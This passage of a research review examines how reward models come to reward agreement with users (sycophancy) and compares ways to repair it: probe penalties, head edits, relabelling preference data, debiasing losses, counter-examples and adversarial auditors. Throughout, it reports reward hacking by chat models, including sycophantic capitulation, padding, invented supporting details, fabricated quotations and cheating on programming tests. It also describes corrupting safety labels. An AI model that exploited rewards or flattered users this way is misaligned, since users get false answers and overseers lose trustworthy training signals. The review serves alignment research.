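In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three feed-forward components had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Patching had its largest effects in the first two layers, up to 30.31 points, and nearly none in the late components. Each correlation covers only one pair of answers because patching all 64 components took about half an hour. Contribution and effect can differ regardless of these figures, but two features of the method may have exaggerated the difference here.

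The near-zero effects in the last layer more likely arise because the patch didn't reach the last token of the preferred answer than because of redundancy, which is Nadaf's explanation. The library replaces outputs only up to the length of the shorter answer, so if the rejected answer is shorter, the last token of the preferred answer keeps its original output. Redundancy would mean that parallel paths make up for the missing component, but only the normalisation and the reward head follow the last feed-forward component, and neither can make up for it. Replacing its output at the last token should therefore change the score by about as much as it contributes to the gap.

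The largest early effects may be inflated too. A change of 30.31 points is almost five times the average gap between the two answers in helpfulness comparisons. Patching matches tokens by position, so a word in the preferred answer receives an early output computed for an unrelated word in the rejected one. Much of the drop in score may come from this mismatch.

The nulling experiments avoid this gap between contribution and effect because they act on the final hidden state, where removing a direction changes the score by exactly its contribution. However, they can't show how information about agreement reaches that state. Patching could show this with answers such as "The answer is 5" and "The answer is 6", which have the same length and differ in one token. Running the comparison with a user who believes 5, one who believes 6 and one with no opinion would help separate the components that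 carry the reward for agreement from those that carry the reward for correctness.

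## Ways of repairing the reward

An engineer who wants a reward model to stop rewarding agreement can change the score it outputs, its weights, the preference data or the training loss. These options differ in how much the engineer must know about the model's hidden states and in whether the model must be retrained.

| Where the repair acts | What changes | What the engineer must know about the hidden states | New training |
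|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A penalty comes off each answer's score | A direction that tracks the unwanted property | Only a small probe |
| Weights | The reward head, or a few internal features, stop contributing | A direction or feature through which the property reaches the score | None |
| Preference data | Some comparisons go in, come out or get the opposite label | Nothing, or features that help find the bad comparisons | Yes |
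| Training loss | An extra term discourages the model from encoding the property | Nothing in advance, but each training pair needs a label for the property | Yes |

### Subtracting a penalty from the score

Papadatos and Freedman trained their sycophancy probe in order to subtract its output from the reward:

$$\hat R(t) = R(t) - \lambda\, S(t)$$

Here $t$ is a prompt with its answer, $R$ is the reward model's score, and $S$ is the probe's output before the sigmoid, which is positive when the probe classifies the answer as sycophantic. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

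Rewards and probe scores come in different units, so Papadatos and Freedman set $\lambda$ by comparing their spreads. For each poem in a calibration set, a chat model called OpenChat-3.5 wrote 32 comments. They computed the standard deviation of the 32 rewards, $\sigma_R$, and of the 32 probe scores, $\sigma_S$, and averaged both over the poems. The rule is

$$\lambda = 0.75 \times \frac{\text{mean}(\sigma_R)}{\text{mean}(\sigma_S)}$$

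If the spreads are 2.0 for the reward and 1.6 for the probe, $\lambda$ is 0.94. An answer with a reward of 5.0 and a probe score of +1.5 then falls to 3.6, while one with a reward of 4.2 and a probe score of −1.0 rises to 5.1 and ranks above the first.

The factor of 0.75 is meant to make the original reward count for more than the probe, but the calibration prompts contained no opinion about the poem. The probe scores may well vary more when a user states one. If their spread doubles to 3.2 while the reward's stays at 2.0, the penalty has a spread of 3.0 and outweighs the reward.

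The test also included poems. A user asked for comments on a poem and either gave no opinion or said they really liked or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which of two comments was more positive. Its choice depended on the order of the comments 17.5% of the time, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Their measure, the positivity gap, is the share of poems for which "I like it" made the comment more positive than the neutral prompt did, minus the same share for "I dislike it". A model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap near zero. Starling-LM, a chat model trained against Starling-RM, had a gap of 63 points (70% minus 7%).

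Papadatos and Freedman then applied best-of-N with up to 32 comments from OpenChat-3.5. As N grew, selecting by UltraRM's own scores widened the gap, while selecting by the penalised reward narrowed it. Starling-RM's own scores already narrowed the gap, and the penalty narrowed it further. One possible reason is that Starling-RM learned only from synthetic preferences, without direct human bias, although the language model that produced them was itself prone to sycophancy. Another is that Starling-RM was too small to learn to favour sycophancy.

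The Starling result points to a risk in penalizing agreement that nulling largely avoids. Nulling removes the reward that the reward head assigns along a direction, so it changes nothing if that reward is already zero. A penalty is subtracted regardless of how much the model rewarded agreement. If agreement earned 0 points, a 1-point penalty makes the reward model score contradicting people above agreeing with them. An engineer should therefore measure the reward for agreement before subtracting anything.

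How much the penalty reduces accuracy is unknown, because Papadatos and Freedman didn't measure it and a poem has no correct verdict. Their rule does allow a rough estimate of how much the penalty lowers the original reward of the chosen answer. If rewards and probe scores are independent, normally distributed and spread as in the calibration set, the penalised reward has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 0.8$ with the original. Best-of-32 on the original reward picks an answer about 2.07 standard deviations above average. On the penalised reward, it picks one whose original reward is only about 1.66 standard deviations above average, so a fifth of the gain is lost. How much this matters depends on how much of the lost reward came from agreement.

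The probe may also partly detect any strong verdict, because the sycophantic comments in its poem training set were positive or negative and the others were neutral. Penalising strong verdicts would make all comments blander. This would also narrow the positivity gap, but it would weaken honest praise and criticism. Scoring strong and neutral comments after a prompt with no opinion would show whether the probe detects strong verdicts.

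*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) instead splits the score into components. It argues that a reward biased towards agreement doesn't distinguish giving in to an authority against the evidence from agreeing because the evidence is strong, so training reinforces both equally. This is too pessimistic about some existing reward models. In Fein and colleagues' tests, for example, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored agreement with users who were right far more often than with users who were wrong. Separate components would still let an engineer lower the reward for giving in without changing the reward for agreeing with strong evidence, provided each component measures what its name suggests.

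### Editing the weights

Once a direction is known, editing the reward head takes one subtraction and adds no computation to scoring. Nadaf proposed this edit for agreement. Fein and colleagues in effect tried it when they nulled an agreement direction in the final hidden state, but this reduced the benefit from users who were right far more than it reduced yielding to users who were wrong. BiasReducer edited the reward head for sycophancy, but its tests didn't vary whether the user was right. In SARM, Zhang and colleagues edited a head weight only for safety.

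*SteerRM* suppresses SAE features in the early layers of a reward model to remove its bias toward Markdown formatting. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted and one plain. They computed how much each feature's average activation differed between the two versions, then ranked the features by the mean of this difference divided by its variance, after rescaling both. This ranking favours features that respond strongly and consistently to formatting. They then set the top ten features to zero and replaced the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction.

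Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models on comparisons where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and the models maintained their overall performance. The repair required no training because it used existing SAEs made for the base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

The borrowed SAEs reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well only in the first ten layers, probably because fine-tuning had changed the later ones. This limit matters less for formatting, a surface property whose features were mostly in layers 1 to 3. Agreement may also be detectable in early layers, but in the chat models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, those layers did not separate agreement with right users from agreement with wrong ones. Suppressing early agreement features would probably reduce the reward for both.

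SAEs trained on the reward model itself might help more. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes training one for each layer of a reward model that scores step-by-step reasoning. The method targeted features linked to reward hacking, where a chat model exploits flaws in the reward, but it did not target agreement with users.

### Removing and relabelling comparisons

If the reward model learned to favor agreement from annotators' choices, the most direct remedy is to correct those choices. Interpretability can help find them among tens of thousands of comparisons.

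Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on hidden states three quarters of the way through the network. For each feature $i$, they added up its activations over all the chosen answers ($h_i^+$) and over all the rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and computed

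$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read texts that activated the features with the largest positive or negative scores and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Thirty-two features got a 5. Shi and colleagues then gave each comparison a score, adjusted for length. The score was higher the more the chosen answer activated the safe features, and the less it activated the unsafe ones, relative to the rejected answer.

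They cleaned the data by removing the comparisons with the lowest scores, and corrupted it by reversing the labels of those with the highest scores. They trained new reward models on the altered data and compared the results with those from two simpler methods, which picked comparisons at random or by the gap between the two answers' rewards. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

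| Change to the data | Basis for picking comparisons | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Remove 4% | Random | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| | Reward gap | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| | SAE features | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| Reverse 5% | Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| | Reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| | SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Reversing 5% of the labels, chosen using the features, cut safety by 20 points and left chat intact. Reversing only 0.5%, about 500 comparisons, lowered safety to 83.1. Cleaning the data raised safety by only 1.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger, though both had little room to improve. The gains also depended on fitting the SAE to safety data. With an SAE trained only on general text, removing 4% of the comparisons lowered safety to 90.3.

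SAFER does not look for or correct a preference for agreement, and its reliance on annotators' choices would be a problem if it were used for that. The method treats a feature that is more active in chosen answers as desirable, which is reasonable when annotators judged safety and mostly got it right. But an engineer correcting for agreement distrusts the annotators' choices. A feature for agreeing with the user would probably be more active in chosen answers, so the method would count it as desirable.

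Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analysed preference data without looking inside a reward model. They converted each answer into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They used an SAE to break these differences down into only 32 features, about four of which were active in each comparison. A language model then named the features, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred when both answers were the same length. Averaged over datasets, the features predicted annotators' choices with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data.

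In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were for harmful or sexual content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 comparisons in which this feature was strongest and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. This raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on everything else changed by no more than the margin of error. A reward model's preference can therefore depend on a small number of labels.

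Movva and colleagues list no feature, in any of the seven datasets, that describes agreeing with a user who is wrong. The closest features concern tone. In Community Alignment, optimistic framing without critique raised an answer's chance of winning by 12 points, while Reddit users tended to prefer answers with a critical stance. In Anthropic's hh data, affirmation and good wishes made no difference.

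Two choices in Movva and colleagues' method make agreement with the user hard to find. They filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, and they computed the features from the answers without the prompt. "The answer is 5" therefore has the same embedding whether the user believes 5 or 6. Including the prompt did not improve predictions overall, but leaving it out would hide whether an answer agrees with a belief the user stated.

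Even a perfect agreement feature would not be enough to repair the reward, because someone also has to check whether the user's claim is correct. Without that check, reversing every comparison in which the annotator chose the agreeing answer would also reverse the ones where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled both the validity of the claim and how far each answer validated the user. With both labels available, it isn't clear what an SAE would add.

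### Changing the training loss

The fourth kind of repair leaves the comparisons alone and changes what training rewards. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise the reward model for carrying information about an unwanted property in its final hidden states. Each training pair has a label $b$ for the property, such as which of the two answers is sycophantic. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict $b$ from $\Delta h$, the chosen answer's hidden state minus the rejected answer's. The reward model then minimises

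$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual preference loss and $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would encourage the model to carry the information.) The bracket compares how probable the classifier finds a pair's own label with how probable it finds the labels of the whole batch. If the classifier can only guess, the two are equal and the penalty is zero. If the labels are evenly split and it gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. Classifier and reward model take turns to learn, so if the reward model moves the information to another direction, the classifier can follow it there. The classifier has two layers, which lets it detect patterns that a linear probe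 would miss.

To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 20%, 40% or 80% of the examples in HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. They put the phrase in the preferred answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of these examples and in the rejected answer in the rest. Some test comparisons were clean, and in others the rejected answer began with the phrase. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean comparisons, then on those with the phrase. InfoRM is an earlier method that compresses the hidden state without targeting a particular property.

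| Examples with the phrase | Phrase on the preferred answer | Standard loss | InfoRM | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 85.2, 83.1 | 86.0, 86.6 | 87.5, 85.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4, 82.6 | 86.3, 87.2 | 87.4, 88.6 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4, 79.7 | 86.4, 84.0 | 87.2, 86.2 |
| 80% | 50% | 86.3, 85.3 | 86.3, 87.5 | 86.2, 90.3 |

In the third row, where the phrase was common and usually marked the better answer, the standard model was 6.7 points less accurate on comparisons with the phrase. The new loss reduced this difference to 1.0 point without lowering accuracy on clean comparisons. In a parallel experiment on length, training with the new loss took 67 minutes instead of 50.

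The last row is harder to interpret. The phrase was equally common on preferred and rejected training answers, so it carried no information about quality. The standard model did slightly worse on comparisons with the phrase, but the model with the new loss did 4.1 points better. Ignoring the phrase would not explain so large an improvement. The new loss may have trained the model to penalize the phrase, which would raise its score on this test because the phrase appears only on rejected test answers. Adding the phrase to some preferred test answers would show whether this happened.

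The experiments on length show overcorrection more clearly. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on comparisons where style favours the worse answer, but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% where style favours the better one. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.4% to 70.2%. Repairs can also interfere with each other. When the phrase appeared in 40% of the examples, usually on the preferred answer, adding a length penalty lowered accuracy on comparisons with the phrase from 88.6% to 84.4%, not far above the standard model's 82.6%.

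A planted phrase such as "Yes, you are right." is a poor stand-in for agreement. Real agreement depends on how the answer relates to what the user said, but a model can recognise the phrase from its words alone.

Unlike a phrase planted at random, real agreement tends to go together with correctness, so this kind of repair could do harm. Suppose 80% of users are right, and annotators choose the correct answer 90% of the time when the user is right and 50% of the time when the user is wrong. Then the chosen answer is correct in 88% of the comparisons where it agrees with the user and in only 56% of the others. Knowing whether the chosen answer is correct therefore helps predict whether it agrees with the user. To hide agreement from the classifier, the reward model would have to encode correctness less clearly too.

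Two other papers come somewhat closer to the real case. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) used a partly synthetic set of 1,727 examples and a loss that discourages dependence on irrelevant attributes, and chat models trained on the resulting rewards gave fewer sycophantic answers. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "I'm really not sure". The training data associates "Yes, you are right." with correct answers, and the test data weakens that link to varying degrees. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 47%, no better than a random model's 49%. This setup includes a mistaken user, but the cue is still a phrase, and the phrase contradicts the rest of the response if it comes before a correct answer, since the user has just suggested a wrong one.

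### Adding comparisons in which the user is wrong

The simplest repair is to take questions with known answers, write prompts in which the user believes something false, and add comparisons that rank the correction higher. This requires no knowledge of hidden states.

The design of these comparisons matters because cases where the user is right determine $\kappa + \alpha$, the points for correctness plus those for agreement, while cases where the user is wrong determine $\kappa - \alpha$. Suppose the existing data fix the sum at 2. In the new comparisons, the user is wrong and the correction is always preferred, so no finite gap fits them perfectly, and the difference grows until training stops, say at 6. With the sum still at 2, $\kappa = 4$ and $\alpha = -2$. The model ranks factual answers correctly, but it now favours contradicting the user in matters of taste and other cases where correctness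 isn't at stake. Adding matching comparisons in which the user is right prevents this. If they also raise the sum to 6, then $\kappa = 6$ and $\alpha = 0$.

In principle, a small number of examples can be enough. If people chose the correction 88% of the time, 100 comparisons would determine a reward difference of 2 to within about 0.6. But a real reward model has billions of weights and could learn something narrower, such as giving lower scores to one template, so the variety of the examples probably matters more than their number.

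*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) applied a similar idea to chat models, using public language tasks to build examples in which a statement's truth does not depend on the user's opinion. After brief training on these examples, the models repeated users' opinions up to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer, and the larger models stopped accepting users' incorrect sums. According to Papadatos and Freedman, the improvement did not extend to survey questions about philosophy and politics.

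Bharadwaj and colleagues used counter-examples to try to correct five biases in reward models, including length, jargon and sycophancy. For each bias, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, and added training comparisons in which the exaggerated version loses. After fine-tuning, the reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority on test pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little or no loss in their RewardBench scores. For sycophancy, however, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

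That increase may reflect overcorrection. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that always rejected it would disagree with them on about half the pairs. The added comparisons were one-sided, the design that makes $\alpha$ negative in the calculation above. With 100 human-judged questions per bias, chance could also explain part of the increase. Because the rewrites mainly added agreeable wording, the result doesn't show how counter-examples with mistaken users would perform.

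Unlike a penalty or an edit to the reward head, training on counter-examples can change the reward model's earlier layers, where the user's claim may already have displaced the correct answer. This training can also change much else in the model, whereas a probe penalty leaves the model unchanged and is easy to remove.

No study covered here compares counter-examples with a repair based on hidden states for cases where the user is wrong. The nearest comparison is an experiment on formatting by Li and colleagues, who planted biased pairs amounting to about 2% of the training data. The standard model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Removing the biased pairs lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, and the new loss did equally well, at 51.2% and 52.0%. But removal lowered accuracy on all four parts of RewardBench, by 3.7 to 7.6 points, while the new loss raised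 it on three of them. The drop after removal is surprisingly large for deleting so little data, so the training runs may have differed in other ways.

Probing and fine-tuning would be easy to compare as repairs for agreement, because both need the same examples. The examples for a probe that separates agreement from correctness also form a balanced set of counter-examples for fine-tuning if they are arranged in pairs with the correct answer preferred. The argument for the probe is that it may need fewer examples. Papadatos and Freedman used 398, and their experiment does not show whether fine-tuning a reward model on that many would work as well.

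## Whether a repaired reward holds up under optimisation

Most tests of these repairs score a fixed set of answers. A chat model trained against the repaired reward writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. A reward model can rank every test answer correctly and still give too much reward for a feature those answers rarely contain.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named after one such failure, in which a correction lowers the reward for one unwanted property and optimisation then shifts towards another. The paper reviews 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning and finds none that reported enough to rule this out. In five, the true quality of the answers fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured an improvement after optimisation but did not report the effect on a stated list of other unwanted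 properties.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful repair from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof uses three abstract properties, which can stand for agreement, praise and correctness. Before the repair, each property earns 1 point per standard deviation, though only correctness has real value. The three are uncorrelated in the test answers. The repair removes the reward for agreement, and the test confirms that agreement now earns nothing while praise and correctness earn the same as before.

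The effect on a chat model depends on how the three properties go together in its own answers. If they follow a normal distribution there, training with strength $\beta$ (the same $\beta$ as in Shapira and colleagues' formula) moves their averages by $\beta \Sigma w$, where $w$ lists the rewards and $\Sigma$ the correlations. Removing the reward for agreement then changes the averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{praise}} = -\beta\,\rho_{AP}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{correctness}} = -\beta\,\rho_{AC}$$

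where $\rho_{AP}$ and $\rho_{AC}$ are the correlations of agreement with praise and with correctness. The table follows the four cases in the proof, with $\beta = 1$.

| $\rho_{AP}$ | $\rho_{AC}$ | Change in praise | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
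| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The same repaired reward model gives all four outcomes, depending on the chat model. The last row resembles a chat model whose users are mostly right. Answers that agree with those users tend to be correct, so rewarding agreement also favoured correct answers, and removing that reward lowers accuracy.

The label "redirection" in the third row is odd because praise falls, but the paper's definition covers any change in another unwanted property, whether up or down. Praise would rise in this model only if it were negatively correlated with agreement, and the proof works equally well with that sign.

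Removing agreement from the reward can also increase praise when the two are uncorrelated, if the amount of optimisation is fixed. Best-of-64 picks an answer whose reward is about 2.34 standard deviations above average. If the reward weights agreement, praise and correctness equally and they are uncorrelated, the chosen answer is about 1.35 standard deviations above average on each. Removing agreement raises the figure for praise and correctness to about 1.66, so even a repair that changes nothing else in the reward produces more praise. GRPO should have a similar effect, because it usually divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, so removing one source of differences magnifies the others.

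Researchers can get around the proof when the test answers come from the chat model itself. They can weight each sampled answer by $e^{\beta r}$, normalise the weights within each prompt and use them to estimate the averages that training would produce. The estimate is unreliable if training favours answers that the model rarely writes.

### Why best-of-N is a milder test

Running best-of-N with the repaired reward model takes little compute and shows which answers it selects, but it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. Suppose a chat model invents supporting evidence for the user's mistake in 1 answer in 100,000, and the reward model scores these answers 10 points above the rest. Best-of-64 would return one about 0.06% of the time, so a test on a few hundred prompts would probably miss the problem. The ideal solution for reinforcement learning at $\beta = 1$ multiplies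 the odds of such answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises their share to 18%.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, so a behaviour rewarded on one prompt can spread to others, and later training starts from a model that already has the behaviour. The two methods can have opposite effects, as they did on Claude 2's tendency to repeat users' misattributions of poems.

Best-of-N is milder overall than reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because it can only choose among answers the policy already writes. It is harsher in one respect, because it always takes the top-scoring answer, however small the lead, whereas reinforcement learning with this penalty responds to the size of the lead.

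An experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite gives a rough measure of the difference. It compared the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models, trained on labels with different amounts of noise, with how well policies optimised against them performed. The rank correlation was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning.

### Length nulling under best-of-64

The repair that comes closest to holding up under optimisation is one for length. Fein and colleagues nulled a length direction in their five reward models and used each model to choose among 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

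Lamparth and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report results for each model. The win rate in the table is how often a judge preferred the answer chosen after nulling to the one chosen before, adjusted for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation with length, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
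| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The gain in mathematics comes entirely from DeBERTa, the one model with a strong preference for long answers there (a correlation of 0.297). The other four average 69.4% both before and after nulling, so it did them no harm in mathematics, but they had hardly any bias to remove. AllenAI-Llama-8B slightly preferred short answers on AlpacaEval, and weakening that preference made its choices worse.

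A fixed test can miss a failure, as the older calibration method by Huang and colleagues shows. The method removed the overall relation between length and score but not the relation within a prompt. Best-of-N compares answers only within a prompt, and when AllenAI-Llama-8B used the calibrated scores to choose among 64 answers, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The success with length is limited evidence that the same repair would work for agreement. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction from other AlpacaEval prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics, so a direction found on multiple-choice questions may not work well enough on open-ended answers. The 64 candidates also came from a chat model with only 1 billion parameters, which limited how sophisticated their exploits of the reward could be.

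Fein and colleagues report no best-of-N test of agreement nulling, and they did not train any policies against their repaired reward models. On fixed answers, agreement nulling had already reduced the reward model's benefit from users who were right by more than it reduced yielding to users who were wrong. The closest result for agreement is from Papadatos and Freedman, whose probe penalty reduced the effect of a user's opinion on feedback about poems in best-of-N sampling with N up to 32.

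### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To see substitution in actual training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They used $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. They then tested the policy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, and on TriviaQA, where it had to give a short factual answer and state its confidence. The AUC in the table measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured sycophancy by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user asked "Are you sure?"

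| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Abandons a correct answer | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy much less accurate on TriviaQA and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure shifting from length to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

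It is less certain that the pressure moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15, with a margin of error for accuracy from 29% to 52% at $\lambda = 8$. The researchers did not check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the trained policy's answers. The length penalty may also have been larger than the length bias. Training without the penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, although a cap of 256 tokens left little room for growth. The experiment may therefore show the effect of rewarding brevity rather than of removing a reward for length. An engineer who subtracts a penalty for agreement could likewise end up rewarding disagreement.

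Sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy already gave in so often that sycophancy had little room to increase. None of the runs included a correction for agreement, so its effect remains untested.

The policy could also exploit other properties. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the same reward model, which tested 17 properties that the model might overvalue. Ten of them raised its scores even though a strong AI judge rated them unfavourably. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation attributed to a named official. The last two would be natural ways to support a user's false belief, and a repair that only removes the reward for agreement would leave the rewards for them in place.

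### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Engineers can't list every such property in advance, so *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find exploits and another to detect them. The first, the "hacker", is a chat model based on Llama-2-7B. The second, the "auditor", is a small neural network that reads the frozen reward model's final hidden state $h$ and estimates the probability $A(h)$ that an answer is genuinely good.

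The hacker learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$R(x,y) + 0.5 \log A(h)$$

minus a penalty for straying from ordinary language. An answer that the auditor considers 10% likely to be genuine thus loses 1.15 points. The auditor trains on preferred answers from the original preference data, which count as genuine, and on the hacker's answers, which count as exploits. It also keeps seeing earlier exploits that had fooled it, so that it does not forget them.

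In the second stage, the auditor is frozen and a fresh policy trains on the reward $R \cdot A(h)^2$. The reward model gave nearly equal scores to 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, but the auditor averaged 0.82 on the genuine answers and 0.19 on the exploits. An answer the auditor scores at 0.82 keeps 67% of its reward, and one it scores at 0.19 keeps 4%. Multiplying only makes sense if the reward model's scores are positive, since keeping 4% of a score of −5 raises it to −0.2. Beigi and colleagues report reward model scores around 0.9, so they presumably rescaled them first.

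Sycophancy was measured as a failure to keep a correct answer when the user disagrees, and length was measured in a separate training run on a different task.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 |
| With a penalty for leaving the starting policy | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 |
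| With InfoRM | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 |
| With the auditor | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 |

The auditor was the only method that prevented nearly all of the rise in sycophancy without reducing helpfulness, though it did not bring sycophancy below its starting level. The test covers only users who object to correct answers, so a policy that had become less likely to accept any correction would also do well on it. Ruling this out requires a matching test in which the user's objection is right.

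### Do sycophancy and length share a mechanism?

Beigi and colleagues also report that sycophantic and overlong answers occupy "nearly identical regions" of the reward model's hidden states. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that mostly keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances. The third kind of exploit, cheating on programming tests, formed its own cluster nearby. Some of this pattern may reflect the difference between programs and prose rather than anything about exploits. Plotting genuine answers to the same prompts would have shown how much of the pattern that difference explains.

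The detection results don't depend on the plot. An auditor trained on sycophancy had an AUC of 0.82 on sycophancy and 0.77 on length. One trained on length had an AUC of 0.79 on length and 0.75 on sycophancy. On programming, their AUCs fell to 0.58 and 0.55.

However, the auditor may partly detect who wrote the answer, because its genuine answers come from a preference dataset and its exploits come from a model under heavy optimisation. Such a detector would also transfer between two tasks in ordinary prose and do poorly on code. Genuine answers written by the model the hacker was trained from would be a better contrast.

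Exploits spread between tasks too. The table shows how often a hacker trained on one kind of exploit used each of the three.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Length | Programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Programming tests | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |

Training on sycophancy raised the rate of length exploits by 27 points, but training on length raised sycophancy by less than 6. Training on programming tests raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, about four times as much as training on length did, although exploits of those tests look different inside the reward model. It also produced nearly as many length exploits as training on sycophancy did. If exploits spread from one reward to another because of a shared region in the hidden states, length and sycophancy should have affected each other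 most. The results fit better with a general tendency for a policy that learns to exploit one reward to exploit others more readily.

Protection, however, followed the same pattern as detection. With an auditor trained only on sycophancy, the policy wrote answers of 178 tokens on the length task, compared with 347 without an auditor. With an auditor trained only on length exploits, sycophancy was 42.1%, compared with 72.4% without one. The auditor trained on programming helped less, with sycophancy at 54.8% and answers of 246 tokens.

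### What the overlap means for a repair of agreement

If agreement and length share a representation in the reward model, a penalty on agreement will also penalise long answers. This is welcome when they are padded. But explaining a user's mistake usually takes more words than endorsing it, so the penalty could also penalise the corrections it was meant to promote. An engineer could check for this by comparing the agreement probe's scores on short and long corrections.

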